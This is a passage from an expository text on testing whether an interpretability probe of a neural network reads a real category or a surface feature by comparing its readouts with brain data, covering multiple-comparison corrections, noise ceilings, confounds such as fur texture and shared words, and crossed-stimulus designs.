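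Splitting the data also reduces false positives. Ryskina, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *Language models align with brain regions that represent concepts across modalities*, looked for voxels that respond consistently to a concept in different formats. They tested each voxel separately on two halves of the stimuli and kept it only if it passed both tests at the 0.05 level. A voxel with no real consistency would pass both about once in 400 times.

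### Correcting for many tests

At the 0.05 level, testing 360 areas that have no real match would produce about 18 false positives. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests, so each area would need a p-value (the probability of a score at least that high if there were no real match) below 0.00014. This makes even one false positive unlikely, but it also misses many real matches.

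Controlling the false discovery rate is less strict. The usual procedure sorts the 360 p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05/360, the second with 2 × 0.05/360, and so on. It accepts the last p-value that falls below its limit and all the smaller ones. If 40 areas pass, the fortieth has a p-value of at most 0.0056, and about two of the 40 may be false positives. The procedure can't show which two, so one of them could be the area that matters most to the researcher's argument.

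Cluster methods rely on neighbouring points on a searchlight map having similar scores. The researcher marks all points above a threshold, groups those that touch, and checks whether any group is larger than expected by chance. Cichy and colleagues used this method and corrected for 16 maps (eight layers in two hemispheres). A significant cluster is evidence of a match somewhere inside it, but not at every point, so a cluster that stretches from V1 to inferior temporal cortex can't support a claim about either area alone.

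A researcher who names two areas in advance needs to correct for only a few tests, which is a practical reason to state the prediction first.

### A match in one area and not in another

Suppose the probe's matrix correlates at 0.10 with inferior temporal cortex and at 0.06 with V1, and each score has a standard error of 0.04. The first score is 2.5 standard errors above zero (p = 0.01) and the second is 1.5 (p = 0.13). These results don't establish that the probe matches inferior temporal cortex but not V1, as the category account predicts, because neither test compares the two areas.

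The data don't support that claim. The scores differ by 0.04. If their errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is √(0.04² + 0.04²), or 0.057, so the difference is only 0.7 standard errors above zero (p = 0.48). A difference this large would often appear even if the two areas matched the probe equally well.

The claim needs a test of the difference between the two scores. Both scores come from the same people, so the researcher should subtract one from the other for each participant and test whether the average difference is greater than zero. Subtracting removes anything that raises or lowers both of a person's scores together, such as how still they lay in the scanner. In the example, the p-value would still be 0.11 even if the errors in the two scores had a correlation of 0.8.

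A real difference between two areas' scores may still reflect the quality of the recordings. Each area has its own noise ceiling, an estimate of the highest score any model could reach there. If the probe scores 0.20 in an area with a ceiling of 0.50, and 0.04 in an area with a ceiling of 0.10, it reaches 40% of the ceiling in both. Dividing by the ceiling makes areas easier to compare, but the ratio is unstable when the ceiling is low. With a ceiling of 0.05, an error of 0.02 in the score changes the ratio by 40 percentage points.

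Auditory cortex is a poor control when the stimuli are silent photographs, because it probably carries too little information about them for any model to match it. It would be a useful control for spoken words, where a probe might be detecting sound. V1 is a better control for photographs. *Shared Representations in Brains and Models Reveal a Two-Route Cortical Organization* (Marcos-Manchón and Fuentemilla, 2025) compared dissimilarity matrices from different people who had seen the same scenes and found the strongest agreement in early visual cortex. A model that fails to match V1 has therefore failed where a match was possible.

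They also warn against using the agreement between people as a ceiling without adjusting it. In an area where each person's matrix correlates at 0.5 with the pattern they all share, two people's matrices would correlate at only about 0.25, because both contain noise. A perfect model has no noise of its own and would score 0.5, twice the supposed maximum. In some of the noisier areas, models scored higher than the agreement between people.

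Comparing two models in each area avoids much of this difficulty. The researcher could train a second probe to detect fur and calculate its readout matrix for the same photographs. Noise in a brain area lowers both probes' expected scores by the same proportion, so it doesn't change which expected score is higher. If the animal probe scores higher in inferior temporal cortex and the fur probe scores higher in V1, unequal ceilings can't explain the reversal. Cichy and colleagues found this kind of reversal between trained and untrained networks.

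### The same concept as a sentence, a word cloud and a picture

A brain area that responds to a concept in the same way in text and in pictures would be a good standard for a category probe, because its response is unlikely to depend on details found in only one format, such as the fur visible in a photograph. To find such areas, Ryskina and colleagues used scans of 17 people who encountered 180 concepts, from "bird" to "willingly", in three formats: sentences, clouds of related words, and pictures. For each voxel, they made one list per format of its average response to each concept, then averaged the correlations between the three lists. A voxel scores highly if, for example, it responds strongly to "bird" and weakly to "art" in every format.

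Ryskina and colleagues combined the voxels that passed both tests with an atlas, which left three regions in the left hemisphere, in the superior temporal, inferior frontal and ventral temporal cortex. They averaged the responses to each concept over its stimuli and compared the resulting matrices with those from 15 language and vision-language models. Every model matched every region better than it matched a baseline with the concepts shuffled. They reported each model's best layer but also chose the best layer for the baseline, so the choice of layer can't explain the match.

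Features that occur only in pictures can't explain the consistent responses to text. But the concept word was printed with every picture and appeared in bold in every sentence and word cloud, so a region could respond consistently to the look or sound of the word "bird" without representing birds. This is a particular concern for the ventral temporal region, which lies next to an area that responds to written words. The models usually received the word as well, so a surface feature of the word could affect both the model data and the brain data.

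The similarity analysis included no region where the researchers predicted that the match would be absent. They came closer to testing a profile with encoding models, which are regressions that predict brain responses from a model's activations. Across all 360 areas of the atlas, the more consistently an area responded to concepts, the better the models predicted its responses. The correlation was 0.79 for sentences and 0.74 for word clouds, but only 0.17 for pictures. A group of visual areas lowered the correlation for pictures, because the vision-language models predicted their responses well even though they didn't respond consistently to concepts. A researcher who looked only at how well the models predicted responses to pictures could have mistaken those accurate predictions for evidence of shared concepts.

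Differences in noise explain some of the relationship. No participant saw the same stimulus twice, so Ryskina and colleagues estimated each area's noise ceiling from the agreement between participants. Dividing by this ceiling lowered the correlation to 0.46 for sentences, 0.63 for word clouds and 0.02 for pictures. Sensitivity to language doesn't seem to explain the rest. In the ventral temporal region, predictions improved with the consistency of the voxels (a mean correlation of 0.33) but not with how much more strongly they responded to sentences than to non-words (0.01).

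### Scenes with and without animals

Marcos-Manchón and Fuentemilla found a clearer contrast between areas. They analysed scans of eight people who had viewed thousands of natural scenes in a 7-tesla scanner, whose stronger magnet gives a cleaner signal than most scanners do. They gave the pictures to 17 vision models and captions of the pictures to 14 language models, then compared both sets of models with each area of the atlas. To test significance, they shuffled the stimuli 10,000 times and controlled the false discovery rate.

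The vision models matched responses in early visual cortex, in a group of ventral areas involved in representing the layout of scenes, and in a group of lateral areas near regions that respond to bodies and movement. The language models matched mainly the lateral group, where they scored higher than the vision models. Their scores in early visual cortex and the ventral group were near zero or negative. Because the vision models scored higher in some areas and the language models in others, differences in noise can't explain the pattern.

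The lateral group also distinguished pictures containing people or animals from the rest, and this was the main dimension that participants' matrices for that group shared. Removing it reduced the agreement between participants by 30.4% in the lateral group, compared with 8.0% in early visual cortex and 3.7% in the ventral group. Marcos-Manchón and Fuentemilla tested these differences and found that the reduction in the lateral group was significantly larger than in either of the others (p < 0.001). They estimated the dimension from the same pictures they used to measure the reductions, which may have inflated all three somewhat, but this seems unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

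The language models processed captions, not images, so they can't have matched the lateral areas by detecting a visual feature such as the texture of fur. But the brain areas may still have responded to texture or to the shape of bodies, since a scene whose caption mentions a dog usually contains both. The contrast between areas therefore rules out a visual surface feature in the models, but not in the brain.

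Results for separate brain areas add less for a probe of a language model, where the likely surface feature is the words themselves. The language models already matched brain responses in the first layer, and a model's score there almost completely predicted the level it reached later (*r* = 0.97). Marcos-Manchón and Fuentemilla suggest that the match mostly reflects which things a caption mentions and depends little on how the sentence combines them.

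The pattern also depended on the stimuli. It largely reappeared in scans of four people who viewed similar scenes, but the lateral group did not stand out in scans of three people who viewed mostly isolated objects. Even a probe that detects the category might therefore show no match in the lateral areas when the stimuli are photographs of single animals and tools.

### Objects and emotions

Two further studies compare brain areas with a model's choices instead of its activations. *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (Du and colleagues, 2024) used 1,854 objects. According to *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026), people and two models, ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, repeatedly picked the odd one out of three objects, making 4.7 million judgements in all. The researchers then fitted 66 dimensions that reproduced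 the choices. The models' dimensions aligned strongly with activity in the fusiform face area and the parahippocampal place area, which responds to scenes.

The two areas respond most strongly to very different things. A rich description of objects would be expected to match both, so such a match isn't evidence for any one category. One of the models' dimensions was "animal-related" and another was "fine-grained pattern", which is close to the confound that worries the person with the animal probe. To tell the two apart, a researcher would have to compare each dimension with each area separately.

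Du, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the behavior-neural gap*, applied the same method to emotion, using 2,180 short videos and brain scans of five people who had watched them. A multimodal model, Qwen2-VL, judged the videos, while a language model, Llama 3.1, judged written descriptions of them. To compare the models with people, the researchers simulated choices from human ratings of the videos. They ran a searchlight over the brain and averaged the scores within predefined areas. The multimodal model matched the brain better than the language model or the human ratings did. Its advantage was especially clear in several areas, including the temporoparietal junction, a region involved in thinking about other people's minds.

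A match in the temporoparietal junction would be evidence for a probe meant to detect "fear" or "joy". But the multimodal model had a similar advantage in the higher visual areas and in an area that responds to motion. Frightening videos may contain more sudden movement or blood than contented ones, and a model given the frames could detect these differences. The tests compare models within each area, so they can't show that the match is stronger in the temporoparietal junction than in visual cortex.

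The choice of videos may also have biased the comparison. For the similarity analysis, Du, Lu and colleagues kept only the videos whose brain responses an encoding model had predicted best (the paper gives both 100 and 1,000 as the number). If that encoding model used features from one of the models being compared, the selection would favour that model. The geometry came from the models' answers, so the result doesn't validate a probe of their activations, such as the emotion vectors from Claude Sonnet 4.5.

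### Category areas that respond to texture

All of these comparisons assume that a match with an area that prefers animals is evidence for the category "animal". *Mid-level visual features underlie the high-level categorical organization of the ventral stream* (Long, Yu and Konkle, 2018) gives a strong reason to doubt this. Long and colleagues distorted pictures of animals and objects until people could no longer recognise them, but kept their local texture and coarse form. These "texforms" still evoked the large-scale organisation of the ventral visual areas. According to *Cortical topographic motifs emerge in a self-organized map of object space*, this included the layout of regions that prefer animate or inanimate things. Measures of curvature and the middle layers of an image network predicted the response patterns well.

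A probe that reads only fur-like texture could therefore match inferior temporal cortex, just as the category account predicts for a probe that reads "animal". The other half of the prediction is also uncertain, because a probe that does read the category could match V1 if simple visual features already separate animals from objects in early visual cortex. *Contributions of early and mid-level visual cortex to high-level object categorization* cites evidence that people can tell animals from objects better than chance when only such features remain.

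These findings don't mean that the category areas detect only texture. In *Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex*, the division between animate and inanimate things still correlated at 0.657 with the dissimilarities in adults' ventral visual cortex after the researchers controlled for four perceptual features. Proklova, Kaiser and Peelen found in *Disentangling Representations of Object Shape and Object Category in Human Visual Cortex* that the preference for animate or inanimate objects also remains when the objects have closely matched shapes. In *On the partnership between neural representations of object categories and visual features in the ventral visual pathway*, Bracci, Ritchie and Op de Beeck (2017) propose looking for such residual effects of category. They argue that the category and feature accounts need to make contrasting predictions about the ventral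 visual areas. For the animal probe, that means choosing photographs for which "animal" and "furry" predict different dissimilarities in inferior temporal cortex.

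## Can surface features of the stimuli produce the same match?

A surface feature such as fur can make a probe match a brain area that prefers animals, but only if categories that evoke similar responses in that area also have similar values of the feature. It isn't enough for each category to have its own value. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, call a feature like this a second-order confound. They imagine one system that responds only to how an object's surface reflects light and another that responds only to its shape. Glossy balloons and light bulbs are alike in both respects, while dogs and light bulbs differ in both, so the two systems would have similar dissimilarity matrices although they respond to different features.

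### One pair of systems, two sets of stimuli

In the simplest demonstration by Dujmović and colleagues, the stimuli are points with two coordinates. In one system, the similarity of two points is exp(−*d*²/(2σ²)), where *d* is the straight-line distance between them and σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. In the other, similarity is the cosine of the angle between the points as seen from the origin, so their distance from the origin has no effect.

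The first dataset has two clusters of 50 points, representing birds and bicycles, centred on (1, 8) and (8, 1). The centres are 9.9 apart and their directions from the origin differ by 76 degrees, so both systems separate the clusters and the systems' matrices correlate highly. In the second dataset, the clusters represent dogs and aeroplanes and are centred on (1, 1) and (8, 8). These centres are also 9.9 apart, but they lie in the same direction from the origin. The system that uses distance still separates the clusters but the one that uses angles does not, so the correlation is low.

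The researchers call the high correlation on birds and bicycles a mimic effect, in which systems that process their inputs differently end up with similar geometries. They call the change between the datasets a modulation effect, in which the similarity of two systems depends on the stimuli. Because of the modulation effect, a second set of stimuli can expose a match that came from mimicry.

### Networks that read a single pixel

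Dujmović and colleagues chose those points and functions to make the effect appear, so they then tested whether it occurs in image networks. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, and added one pixel to each photograph at a position that depended on its category. Networks trained on the altered photographs classified them perfectly, but did little better than chance when the pixel was missing. A network trained on the original photographs did not use the pixel.

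In one condition, a search procedure arranged the ten positions so that the distances between them correlated above 0.90 with the distances between categories in the normal network. Categories with similar activations in the normal network therefore had pixels close together. On pictures containing the pixels, the pixel-reading networks matched the normal network about as well as two normally trained networks match each other. The match was much weaker when the distances between positions were unrelated or inversely related to the normal network's distances.

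The arrangement of the pixels made a difference, which it should not have done if all these networks had learned similar features and differed only in the final step that turns activations into a category.

The next experiment replaced the normal network with recordings from the inferior temporal cortex of two macaques that had seen 3,200 images in eight categories. The researchers added a white patch, five pixels by five, to each image and trained networks from scratch. When the patch positions mirrored the distances between categories in the monkeys' responses, networks that relied on the patches matched those responses as well as networks trained on natural images did. The main analysis averaged the images by category, which left only 28 distances to compare, but the full matrix gave similar results.

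Ordinary photographs don't contain a patch positioned to match brain data, so the final experiment placed the confound without using any brain data. It used 910 images of human and animal faces and bodies and of natural and artificial objects, and tested the networks on the 92 pictures from Kriegeskorte and colleagues' comparison of monkeys and humans. The researchers placed the pixels by hand, putting those for all the animate categories close together and those for faces closer to each other than to those for bodies. Networks that used these pixels matched human inferior temporal cortex as well as networks trained on natural photographs did. Placing the pixels at random weakened the match significantly.

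A surface feature can therefore match the brain's distances by following the hierarchy of categories, as many features probably do, even if it doesn't fit those distances in detail. Pictures of dogs and cats are likely to resemble each other in shape, colour and texture more than they resemble pictures of ships. An animal probe also has an advantage in matching the brain, because its training labels already build the top level of this hierarchy into its readouts.

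The experiments don't show that any published match has this cause. Dujmović and colleagues acknowledge this in their discussion, though they call the error "probable" when they report the last experiment. A shorter version from 2024, *Inferring DNN-Brain Alignment Using Representational Similarity Analyses Can Be Problematic*, argues that existing datasets are likely to contain second-order confounds but doesn't identify one.

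Malhotra and Bowers (2024), in *Predicting brain activation does not license conclusions regarding DNN-brain alignment*, identified a surface feature that contributes to a published score. The macaque images showed objects on randomly chosen backgrounds, and some objects appeared in the same pose on several backgrounds. For each of four networks, they fitted an encoding model to predict the monkeys' responses from the network's. They then tested it on 168 pairs of images in which the network saw the same object as the monkey, but on a different background. The variance explained fell by more than half. The drop may overstate the role of backgrounds, since a new background can also disturb a network's response to the object. Their score also came from regression, whereas RSA correlates dissimilarity matrices. Still, much of the apparent match in responses to objects seems to have come from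 the backgrounds.

Even a comparison between ordinary models can select the wrong one. *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) simulated judgements from each network in a set, then checked whether the best-fitting network was the one that had generated them. This was true less than 80% of the time, even with millions of judgements. The simulations used behavioural data, which are usually much less noisy than functional MRI data.

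### Shared geometry as the only claim

Defenders of RSA can reply that the method is only meant to detect shared geometry. Dujmović and colleagues accept that many researchers use "similar representations" as shorthand for "similar geometries". They also describe holism, the philosophical position that a representation gets its meaning from its relations to the system's other representations. For a holist, two systems with the same distances between their representations represent the stimuli alike, whatever features produced those distances, so the pixel-reading networks aren't a counterexample.

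Geometry also matters for later stages of processing, which may depend on which stimuli evoke similar responses rather than on which neurons carry the difference. That is a good reason to ignore how the information is spread over neurons, but Dujmović and colleagues argue that it does not justify ignoring which properties of the stimuli produce the geometry.

Their other answer is the modulation effect, in which a pixel-reading network resembles a normal one only when the pixels are present. Even a holist therefore can't treat the match as a lasting fact about the two systems. *Deep convolutional neural networks are not mechanistic explanations of object recognition* (2024) adds that different similarity measures identify different mechanisms as common to a network and a brain, and that the method gives no way to decide which mechanism matters for recognising objects.

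The reply doesn't settle the question for a probe, because the researcher wants to know whether the probe detects the category "animal" or fur, and the two can have the same geometry on the photographs tested.

### Mugs that look like animals

Researchers can also choose pictures that separate category from appearance. Proklova and colleagues used objects with closely matched shapes. They also measured how visually different the objects were and used regression to remove the contribution of those differences from the dissimilarities between brain responses. Category still predicted the remaining dissimilarities in several clusters of voxels. The researchers suggest that visual properties and category coexist in areas further forward in the visual system.

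The result depended on the recording method. *Disentangling the representations of object shape and object category in the brain* (Proklova, 2017) applied the same kind of correction to MEG recordings and found no remaining category information. Proklova concludes that MEG is less sensitive to category information that is independent of shape. If a probe stops matching MEG data after the correction, this lower sensitivity may be the reason.

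*Shape Similarity, Better than Semantic Membership, Accounts for the Structure* reports that animate and inanimate objects did not form separate clusters in single-neuron recordings from monkey inferior temporal cortex, contrary to what Kriegeskorte and colleagues had found. Linear classifiers could still tell them apart better than chance, even after the researchers had minimised the visual similarity within each category. The paper attributes this to tight subgroups, such as faces and four-limbed animals, which a linear classifier can put on the same side of its boundary. Such a brain area carries information about the category, but its dissimilarity matrix would be a poor standard for judging a probe that reads the category.

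Differences in appearance can also be mistaken for finer distinctions among animals. According to *Untangling the Animacy Organization of Occipitotemporal Cortex*, a graded response to how much an animal resembles human faces and bodies "masquerades as an apparent animacy continuum". This weakens the earlier suggestion to compare pairs within a category. An area might respond more similarly to an otter and a spaniel than to an otter and an eel because otters and spaniels have more human-like faces and limbs than eels. A probe that detected faces could rank the pairs the same way.

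Bracci, Ritchie and colleagues (2019), in *The Ventral Visual Pathway Represents Animal Appearance over Animacy*, used objects that look like animals, such as a mug in the shape of a cow. A system that represents what things are should respond to the cow-shaped mug much as it does to an ordinary mug, while one that represents how things look should respond more as it does to a cow. They coded each possibility as a matrix of zeros and ones and correlated both with the matrices from brains, networks and human judgements.

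*A computational deep learning investigation of animacy perception in the human brain*, which reuses the data, reports that two image networks, VGG-19 and GoogLeNet, correlated strongly with the matrix that groups the lookalikes with objects and showed no sign of correlating with the one that groups them with animals. The networks' grouping agreed with human judgements of what is animate. In the ventral visual cortex, by contrast, responses to lookalikes were close to those to real animals and distinct from those to other objects of the same kind, even when participants had to report that the lookalikes were not animals.

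Given these results, a match with the ventral visual cortex on these pictures would count against an animal probe, because a probe that detects eyes and legs would match and one that correctly scores the cow-shaped mug as an object would not. People's answers to the question "is this an animal?" would be a better standard here than the responses of their visual cortex.

The brain does register what the mug really is, but late. In *The representational dynamics of the animal appearance bias in human visual cortex*, Chen, Leys and colleagues (2023) recorded EEG while people looked at the same kinds of pictures. The earliest responses to lookalikes were very similar to those for animals. Responses that reflected the lookalikes' true identity appeared later and were weaker. A researcher could compare a probe with these later responses, but the weaker signal would make a real match easier to miss.

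### Sentences with the same words

With language models, the most obvious surface feature is the words in each sentence. Two sentences that share most of their words will probably evoke similar responses in a model and in a brain, even if neither system represents what the sentences mean.

A functional MRI experiment with 30 participants separated shared words from shared meaning. Its 108 sentences included six groups, each with its own core vocabulary. Within a group, some sentences used nearly the same words in different roles. For example, a cameraman might give equipment to a director in one sentence and receive it from the director in another.

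The researchers compared responses in the brain's language areas with four kinds of model. The simplest averaged the vectors of a sentence's words, ignoring their order. The second kind was transformers. The other two represented the sentence's structure explicitly. One used a graph, and the other, a hybrid, used a separate vector for each role, such as agent or location.

| Model | Correlation with the brain, 918 pairs within groups |
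|---|---|
| Average of word vectors | −0.204 |
| Transformers | −0.045 |
| Graph | 0.047 |
| Hybrid | 0.070 |

Across all 5,778 pairs, every model correlated positively with the brain, and the transformers did no better than averaged word vectors (a difference of 0.001). Most of those pairs have few words in common, so a model could match the brain by word content alone. Among pairs with a shared vocabulary, the transformers' match disappeared. A researcher who tested only the full set could easily have attributed the positive result to meaning.

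Most of the transformers were older models, so the result may not hold for current ones, although the newer Llama 3 also had negative correlations in most of its layers. The result also doesn't show that transformers ignore sentence structure. When 502 other people rated how similar the sentences were in meaning, the transformers' similarities correlated with their ratings at 0.639 within the groups, compared with 0.437 for averaged word vectors.

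Sentence length was a second confound, even though the analysis already controlled for how much two sentences differed in length. The brain matrices had an unexpected grid pattern, which the researchers traced to pairs of long sentences. These evoked similar responses, while pairs of short sentences did not. Controlling for this as well left the main results much the same. Some visual confound may also remain, because on pairs within groups the graph model matched visual cortex better than it matched the language areas.

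Other experiments suggest that simple features can also explain much of the match between encoding models and brain responses. Shuffling the words of a sentence removes most of its structure but made predictions of brain responses only modestly worse. In an analysis that controlled for several confounds, the rate at which words appeared and static word vectors, which are the same for a word in every context, together accounted for most of the variance that transformers could explain.

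A word's position in its sentence can have a similar effect. Gillioz (2024), in *Alignment of Large Language Models and Brain Activity*, compared the language model GPT-2 XL with recordings from electrodes inside people's brains as they read or listened to sentences, and found that word position was one of the hidden factors that affected the alignment score. If the signal at an electrode rises as a sentence goes on, and the model's activations also change with position, the two will be correlated whatever the words are.

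When the stimuli are stories or other continuous texts, the closeness of sentences in time can make the two matrices match. Neighbouring sentences usually share a topic, and a language model's activations for one sentence depend on those before it. As with pictures, brain responses recorded close together resemble each other for reasons unrelated to the stimuli, so both matrices will have small distances between neighbours. Comparing separate scanning runs again helps, if the sentences come in a different order in each. For an encoding model, researchers should hold out whole stories, because a random split would put one sentence in the training data and its neighbour in the test data.

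The robustness tests in *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* count against some of these explanations. The correlations between language models and functional MRI responses remained after dimensionality reduction and with new similarity measures, so they don't depend on the number of dimensions or on a particular measure. They also appeared only in models trained on human language, so the architecture alone can't produce them.

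But a model trained on human language also learns which words are related, so this finding can't separate word content from sentence meaning. The correlations also depended on positional encoding, the part of a transformer's input that marks each word's position. This could equally mean that the match reflects how word order changes meaning or that position itself contributes, as in Gillioz's recordings.

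### Removing a feature that someone has measured

If a researcher has measured a surface feature, a partial correlation can remove its contribution. Suppose people rate how furry each photograph looks, and the researcher builds a surface matrix from the differences between ratings. Let *a* be the rank correlation between the probe and brain matrices, *b* the one between probe and surface, and *c* the one between brain and surface. The partial rank correlation between probe and brain is

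(*a* − *bc*) / √((1 − *b*²)(1 − *c*²)).

Suppose *a* is 0.83, *b* is 0.90 and *c* is 0.85. If fur alone explained the match, the correlation between probe and brain would be 0.90 × 0.85, or 0.765. The actual correlation is 0.065 higher. Dividing that difference by 0.230 gives a partial correlation of 0.28, so the match is weak once fur is controlled for.

Even that remainder depends on how well the researcher measured fur. Random errors in the ratings lower both *b* and *c*, which makes fur seem less important than it is. If errors had lowered each by only 5%, the true values would be about 0.95 and 0.89, and the partial correlation would be about −0.12. The remaining match would then be due entirely to variation in fur that the ratings had missed.

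Variance partitioning uses the same three correlations to divide the variance in the brain matrix. The researcher fits one regression with the probe matrix, one with the surface matrix and one with both, then compares how much of that variance each explains. In the example, the probe matrix alone explains 69% (0.83²), the surface matrix alone explains 72%, and the two together explain 74%.

| Part of the variance in the brain matrix | Share |
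|---|---|
| Only the probe explains it | 2% |
| Only the surface feature explains it | 6% |
| Either one explains it | 67% |
| Neither explains it | 26% |

The probe adds only about two percentage points to what fur already explains, but the 67% that either could explain may still be due to the category. If the brain area responds to the category and nearly all the animals are furry, controlling for fur also removes most of the category's effect. A small remainder is therefore weak evidence against the category account, and a large one is weak evidence for it when the ratings are poor. The photographs include too few hairless animals and furry objects to tell the two explanations apart.

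A comparison with an untrained network can show that a match depends on learning, but not that the network learned the category. In experiments by Dujmović and colleagues, networks with the same architecture matched the brain well or badly depending on where the pixels were placed in their training pictures, and none of them had learned anything about the objects.

None of these corrections can remove the effect of a feature that nobody has measured. If the probe actually detects eyes, controlling for fur will leave much of the match, and the researcher may take what remains as evidence for the category. Dujmović and colleagues say they know of no statistical method that fully removes confounds when the stimuli are as complex as photographs and the confounds are unknown.

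### Furry objects and hairless animals

Changing the stimuli is more reliable than correcting the analysis. For the animal probe, the researcher could collect 20 photographs of each of four kinds: furry animals, hairless animals (frogs, eels), furry objects (slippers, paint rollers) and hairless objects. The category and fur matrices for these 80 photographs would have a correlation of about −0.01. With 40 furry animals and 40 hairless tools instead, the two matrices would be identical.

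With the crossed photographs, a probe that tracks the category should give a frog scores closer to an otter's than to a chisel's, while a probe that tracks fur should give it scores closer to the chisel's. The brain area has to pass the same test, since an area that groups the frog with the chisel can't serve as a standard for "animal".

Each additional feature doubles the number of kinds of photograph needed. Crossing the category with nine features would take 1,024 kinds, and many of them, such as a furry, eyeless animal with wheels, don't exist. Jozwik, Najarro and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling five dimensions of animacy in human brain and behaviour*, dealt with several properties at once by optimising a set of 128 images with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and selects candidates. Their five properties included "being alive" and "looking like an animal", which Bracci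 and colleagues had shown can occur separately.

Dujmović and colleagues also recommend testing on a wider variety of datasets and using "controversial stimuli", images chosen because two models make contrasting predictions about them. The two models could be an animal probe and a fur probe trained on the same layer. The researcher would search for photographs on which the probes disagree and show them to people in the scanner. This reserves expensive scanning time for pictures that can distinguish the two accounts.

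### How much a match should count

The value of a match as evidence depends on how likely it would have been if the probe read only a surface feature. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the match if the probe reads the category, divided by its probability if the probe reads only a surface feature. Multiplying the odds before the experiment by this ratio gives the updated odds that the probe reads the category rather than only a surface feature.

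Suppose a researcher initially considers the two accounts equally likely. On ordinary photographs, a match might have a probability of 0.9 under the category account and 0.6 under the surface account. These numbers are invented, but the probability under the surface account should be high, given how easily pixel-reading networks matched the brain. A match is then 1.5 times as likely under the category account, so observing one raises that account's probability from 50% to only 60%. On crossed photographs, the probabilities might be 0.8 and 0.1. A match is then 8 times as likely under the category account, and observing one raises that account's probability to 89%.

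A failure to match would lower the probability to 20% with the ordinary photographs and to 18% with the crossed ones. An ordinary comparison can therefore cast doubt on a probe almost as well as a crossed one, although it provides much weaker support when there is a match. It could be a sensible first test where suitable brain data already exist.

The figure of 89% assumes that fur is the only surface feature the probe might be reading. The researcher might instead think that, if the probe reads a surface feature, there is an even chance that it is something other than fur, such as eyes, which the photographs don't separate from the category. The probability of a match would still be 0.6 if the probe read that other feature, so the average probability of a match under the surface account rises from 0.1 to 0.35. After a match on the crossed photographs, the probability that the probe reads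 the category would then be only 70%.

The choice of brain area can matter even more. If the stimuli include cow-shaped mugs and the probe is compared with the ventral visual cortex, a probe that reads category might have only a 20% chance of matching, while one that reads animal-like appearance might have a 70% chance. A match would then lower the probability that the probe reads category from 50% to 22%.

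## What happens when brain alignment is checked against evidence from inside the model?

Layers where probes are more accurate sometimes also match the brain better. But when researchers removed the parts of language models that best matched a brain signal, the models lost far less accuracy than when they removed the parts with the largest measured effect on the answer.

### Probe accuracy in a syntactic area

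The closest study to the comparison proposed for the animal probe is about grammar. In *Language Models That Accurately Represent Syntactic Structure Exhibit Higher Representational Similarity*, Fresen, Choenni and colleagues (2024) asked whether the layers from which a probe reads grammar most accurately are also the most brain-like. They used layers 4 to 11 of five transformers, 40 layers in all. Two of the transformers were trained on Dutch and three on about a hundred languages.

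Fresen and colleagues' probe recovers a sentence's dependency structure, which links each word to the word it depends on and labels the link ("subject", for example). The probe estimates the distance between every pair of words from their activations, connects the words with the set of links that has the smallest total distance, and then predicts the links' labels and directions. Its score is the percentage of links it places and labels correctly. The researchers trained it on more than 13,000 Dutch sentences and scored it on 60 others against an automatic parser's output.

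Sixteen people had read the same 60 sentences in a functional MRI scanner. The researchers used the voxels from a small sphere in the left posterior middle temporal gyrus, an area associated with syntax. For each layer of each model, they averaged the activations over the words of each sentence, computed a dissimilarity matrix of the sentences and correlated it with the matrix from each reader's voxels.

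Layers with higher probe accuracy matched the brain area better (p < 0.001). The researchers then gave the models sentences scrambled so that no meaningful run of three or more words remained. The average correlation with the brain fell from 0.086 to 0.029, and it no longer rose with probe accuracy.

This result relates two summary numbers for each layer. The dissimilarity matrices did not include the probe's readouts. They contain distances between whole sentences, while the probe uses distances between words within a sentence. A layer could do well on both because it represents most properties of language well. Scrambling shows that word meanings alone can't explain the match, but it destroys a sentence's meaning along with its grammar. Fresen and colleagues say they can't conclude that accurate syntax causes the similarity. They also tested only one brain area, so the match may not be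 specific to syntax. The study makes it more plausible that a probe for syntax and a syntactic area respond to related information, but it does not validate the probe.

Complex sentences lowered the probe's accuracy but raised the match with the brain. Fresen and colleagues suggest that these sentences produce a stronger signal in this brain area, which would make any match easier to detect. A better match on some stimuli is therefore not evidence that the network represents them better.

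Kauf, Tuckute and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Lexical-Semantic Content, Not Syntactic Structure, Is the Main Contributor to ANN-Brain Similarity*. They systematically altered 627 English sentences and attributed most of the similarity between models and the brain's language network to word meanings. But they used regression and the whole language network, whereas Fresen and colleagues used RSA and one area, so either difference could explain the disagreement.

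### Interpretable features that predict voxels

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features from a very large dictionary. People can often label a feature by reading the texts that activate it most. In *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models*, Lepori, Kay and Tuckute (2026) used features from Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, to predict the responses of individual voxels in eight people who had listened to 200 sentences, three times each, in a 7-tesla scanner.

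The method is an encoding model, so it uses no dissimilarity matrices. For each voxel, one regression selects an average of 18 features from about 32,000, and another fits their weights. The method also includes the language model's surprisal, which is high when a sentence contains words to which the model assigned low probability.

The features predicted the responses about as well as the full activations did. Surprisal alone was enough to predict the voxels that respond most to difficult sentences, while the features improved predictions for voxels that respond most to abstract or concrete meanings. In 156 of the 160 voxels that respond most to abstract sentences, the regression selected a feature for descriptions of places, and this feature lowered the predicted response.

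Lepori and colleagues also examined voxels that earlier analyses had left unexplained. One group responded to sentences about people, pronouns and emotions. The researchers then searched more widely for voxels with the same profile, without using anatomy to choose them. In the five participants with more than three such voxels, 143 of the 178 (80%) lay in a region associated with thinking about other people's minds.

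This study uses the features to help interpret the brain. Lepori and colleagues say that their method requires the features only to be interpretable and to predict the voxels, not to have a causal role in the language model. The account of these voxels depends on the "people" label being correct, so a researcher could not use their responses to confirm the label. The voxels' location gives the label some independent support, because that region's role was already known.

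One of the two features that the regressions selected most often in the language network tracks the number of tokens in a sentence. All the sentences had the same number of words, so the feature mainly indicates whether a sentence contains rare words, which the model splits into several tokens. A surface feature can therefore be among the best predictors of responses in language areas even when the regression already includes surprisal.

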